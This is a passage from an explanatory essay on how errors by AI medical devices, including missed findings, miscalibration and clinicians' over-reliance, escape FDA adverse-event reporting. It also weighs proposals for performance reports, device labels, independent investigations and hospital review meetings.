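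The miscalibration also matters for judging the physician. Suppose a treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 50 percent, and a physician who trusts the device's 80 percent estimate treats all 100 patients. If the estimate were right, treating everyone would be sensible, although 20 patients would not need it. But only 30 are ill, so 70 are treated needlessly. Anyone reviewing one of those 70 cases would see a reasonable decision with an unlucky result, even though the physician had trusted a faulty device.

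Babic and colleagues also describe a device that calculates well but expresses its result in a form that people misread. It reports the risk of diabetes as log odds, a scale that statisticians use, which converts to a probability as follows:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

A device that reports risk as log odds shows 0 for a 50 percent chance, which a busy clinician relying on the device could take to mean no risk. The device would not have malfunctioned, so the company would have to report the mistake only if it may have contributed to a death or serious injury.

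### Silent devices and ignored ones

A missed finding is hard to report for a different reason. Suppose the emergency department's software finds 95 of every 100 bleeds, as stated on its label. A physician who opened every scan would find four of the five it misses, but this physician opens only the flagged ones, so five patients leave without a diagnosis instead of one. The software has met its specification, and it gave no wrong warning that could later attract attention. Only someone who compared the unflagged scans with the patients' later diagnoses would discover the omission errors.

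Clinicians may also stop using a tool without reporting a problem. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage department where physicians ignore a decision support tool because it does not help them. The physicians do not report a malfunction, so the manufacturer has nothing to pass on to the FDA. Babic and colleagues compare this to crime statistics that count arrests and leave out offences for which nobody is caught.

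A tool that clinicians ignore causes no commission errors, so it may have no adverse event reports even if its advice is often wrong. A good tool that clinicians use carefully may also have none. Patients may be harmed when clinicians ignore correct advice, and that harm is as unlikely to reach the database as harm from trusting a tool too much.

### Regular reports on performance

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report on their devices' performance even when nobody has been hurt. Every quarter, a company would tell the FDA about any significant update to the training data or substantial change in the conditions of use. It would also report how the device performed, with results for different groups of patients and checks on whether similar patients receive similar results.

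The deployment reports would help with two kinds of change. The mix of patients can shift, as when older, thinner men use a glucose device developed on obese younger men. The link between patients' characteristics and their illnesses can also change, as when a hospital moves a triage tool from general admissions to intensive care. Either change can make a device less accurate without any fault in its code.

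Performance reports could reveal miscalibrated devices that MAUDE misses. They would also give researchers studying reliance the share of outputs that are wrong, which neither MAUDE nor the experiments provide. To show how many clinicians followed the wrong outputs, companies would also have to record whether users accepted or overrode each one, which Babic and colleagues do not propose.

### Labels that state who the device was tested on

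Babic and colleagues also support the legal scholar Sara Gerke's proposal that devices carry something like the nutrition labels on food. A label could state which patients the company tested the device on. If those were white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a clinician in California would have reason to doubt a result for a young Black woman. The federal office that oversees health IT has finalized a similar requirement for predictive tools in certified health records, so labels could also cover software outside the FDA's control.

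With a label, an investigator could compare the patient with the tested population, which would make it easier to judge whether the clinician's trust was reasonable, but could not tell whether the clinician had read the label. Babic and colleagues expect labels to reduce analysts' errors "massively", which seems optimistic given that some people have misread home ECGs during heart attacks.

### Independent investigation of serious events

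Babic and colleagues also want an independent investigator to examine deaths and serious injuries before the report is filed. In the HeartFlow case, the investigator could have checked the company's finding that an analyst made the mistake and asked the hospital what the physician did with the negative result. For a software error, the investigator could also ask for the record of when the physician opened the images.

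The number of investigations could be small. Babic and colleagues' sample contains 84 injuries and two deaths over 14 years, or about six a year. The reporting deadlines are a bigger obstacle, but companies could file on time and add the investigator's findings in a follow-up report.

An investigation would still begin only after someone had noticed harm, so this proposal would do little to uncover missed findings or near misses.

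### Hospital meetings about AI failures

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss deaths and complications to learn from them. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose similar meetings for errors and near misses that involve AI. The meetings would be "blameless", with participants looking for causes to fix instead of individuals to punish.

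A clinician would start a review by describing the tool, its input and output, and what a safe output would have been. Investigators would then try to preserve the software version, the interface and the logs. The group would classify the event by what triggered it, how the risk arose, how it affected care and what should change, and would name someone responsible for making the change.

Mui and colleagues would have reviewers trace how a wrong output passed through the interface and the clinician's interpretation to the patient, because they consider blaming either the AI or the clinician a false choice. This approach suits cases of clinician reliance much better than a coding rule that allows only one root cause. The review meetings would also cover tools that the FDA does not regulate, including consumer chatbots that clinicians use for patient care without the hospital's approval.

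Mui and colleagues include "action taken" in the minimum information for a review in their text, but omit it from their table of 12 fields for clinicians to fill in. This omission matters for assessing reliance, because a hospital that copied the table could record in full what the AI recommended without recording what the clinician did. Even a complete review would rarely establish what the clinician would have decided without the AI.

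The published test of the method is also weak. Two clinicians classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's four authors. All five cases concern what might happen if a clinician accepted bad advice, so the reviewers never had to determine whether a clinician had actually accepted it. In one case, the AI relied on a pill bottle that gave a daily dose of methotrexate and missed the danger of confusing daily with weekly dosing. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals still need to try the method on new events.

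These reviews alone would not fill the gaps in MAUDE, because hospitals would keep most of the findings internal. Mui and colleagues suggest sharing some de-identified cases through registries or published reports.

### What the FDA has asked for since 2025

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect changes in their inputs and outputs. Comments were due by 1 December (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The topics included sources of data, signs that a device needs reassessment, and how people interact with the device. The agency stated in its *Request For Public Comment* that it was not proposing any policy changes.

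In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which can accept open-ended questions and give varying answers. The agency is considering ranking their risk by how independently they act and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists several ways of monitoring them that the FDA raised:

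- Periodic re-benchmarking would repeat standard tests on the device. It could show that the device had become less accurate, but not how clinicians responded.
- Monitoring for drift would look for gradual changes in performance, with the same limit.
- In sample-based review, clinicians would periodically check some of the device's outputs. They could find errors that nobody had reported, including missed findings, and could compare each error with what the treating clinician did.

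The last method would need large samples to measure reliance. If 2 percent of outputs are wrong, a review of 500 outputs would include about ten errors. If reliance raised the rate of wrong decisions by 18 percentage points, as in the dermatology experiment, those ten errors would lead to only about two extra wrong decisions.

The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This would require effective monitoring, but about 95 percent of machine-learning devices have no reports in MAUDE.

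The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out the ideas in it. The FDA had received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice, by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its article *GenAI*. Neither the 2025 request nor the 2026 paper requires anyone to monitor a device. The January guidance on decision support, in contrast, was final when issued, and it relaxed oversight.

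### Burden and fear of blame

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber supports the FDA's two-part ranking of risk in principle and wants rules that hospitals can carry out.

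Quarterly reports would add little paperwork for the FDA. One for each of the 1,357 devices on its AI list would come to about 5,400 a year, compared with over two million device reports now. Gathering the data would take much more work. To check whether a device's 80 percent probability is accurate, a company has to learn which patients were actually ill, and that information is in hospital records. Small companies and small hospitals would find this hardest, and the FDA has not settled how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians and institutions.

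Babic and colleagues argue that the present system already burdens manufacturers for little benefit. Manufacturers spend effort on reports about ordinary product faults that reveal little about AI. Replacing some of those reports with performance data might therefore be less work for them than adding a new requirement.

Clinicians may have a stronger reason to resist, because a record showing that a physician accepted a wrong result without opening the images would help a patient's lawyer as well as researchers. Mui and colleagues try to reduce this fear by keeping blame out of their meetings, but a hospital's promise does not bind a court. Fear of liability can also change care, as with the two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment who felt compelled to follow up marks they doubted. If hospitals recorded every time a clinician overrode the software, more clinicians might defer to it to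 protect themselves, and the monitoring would then increase the reliance it was meant to measure.
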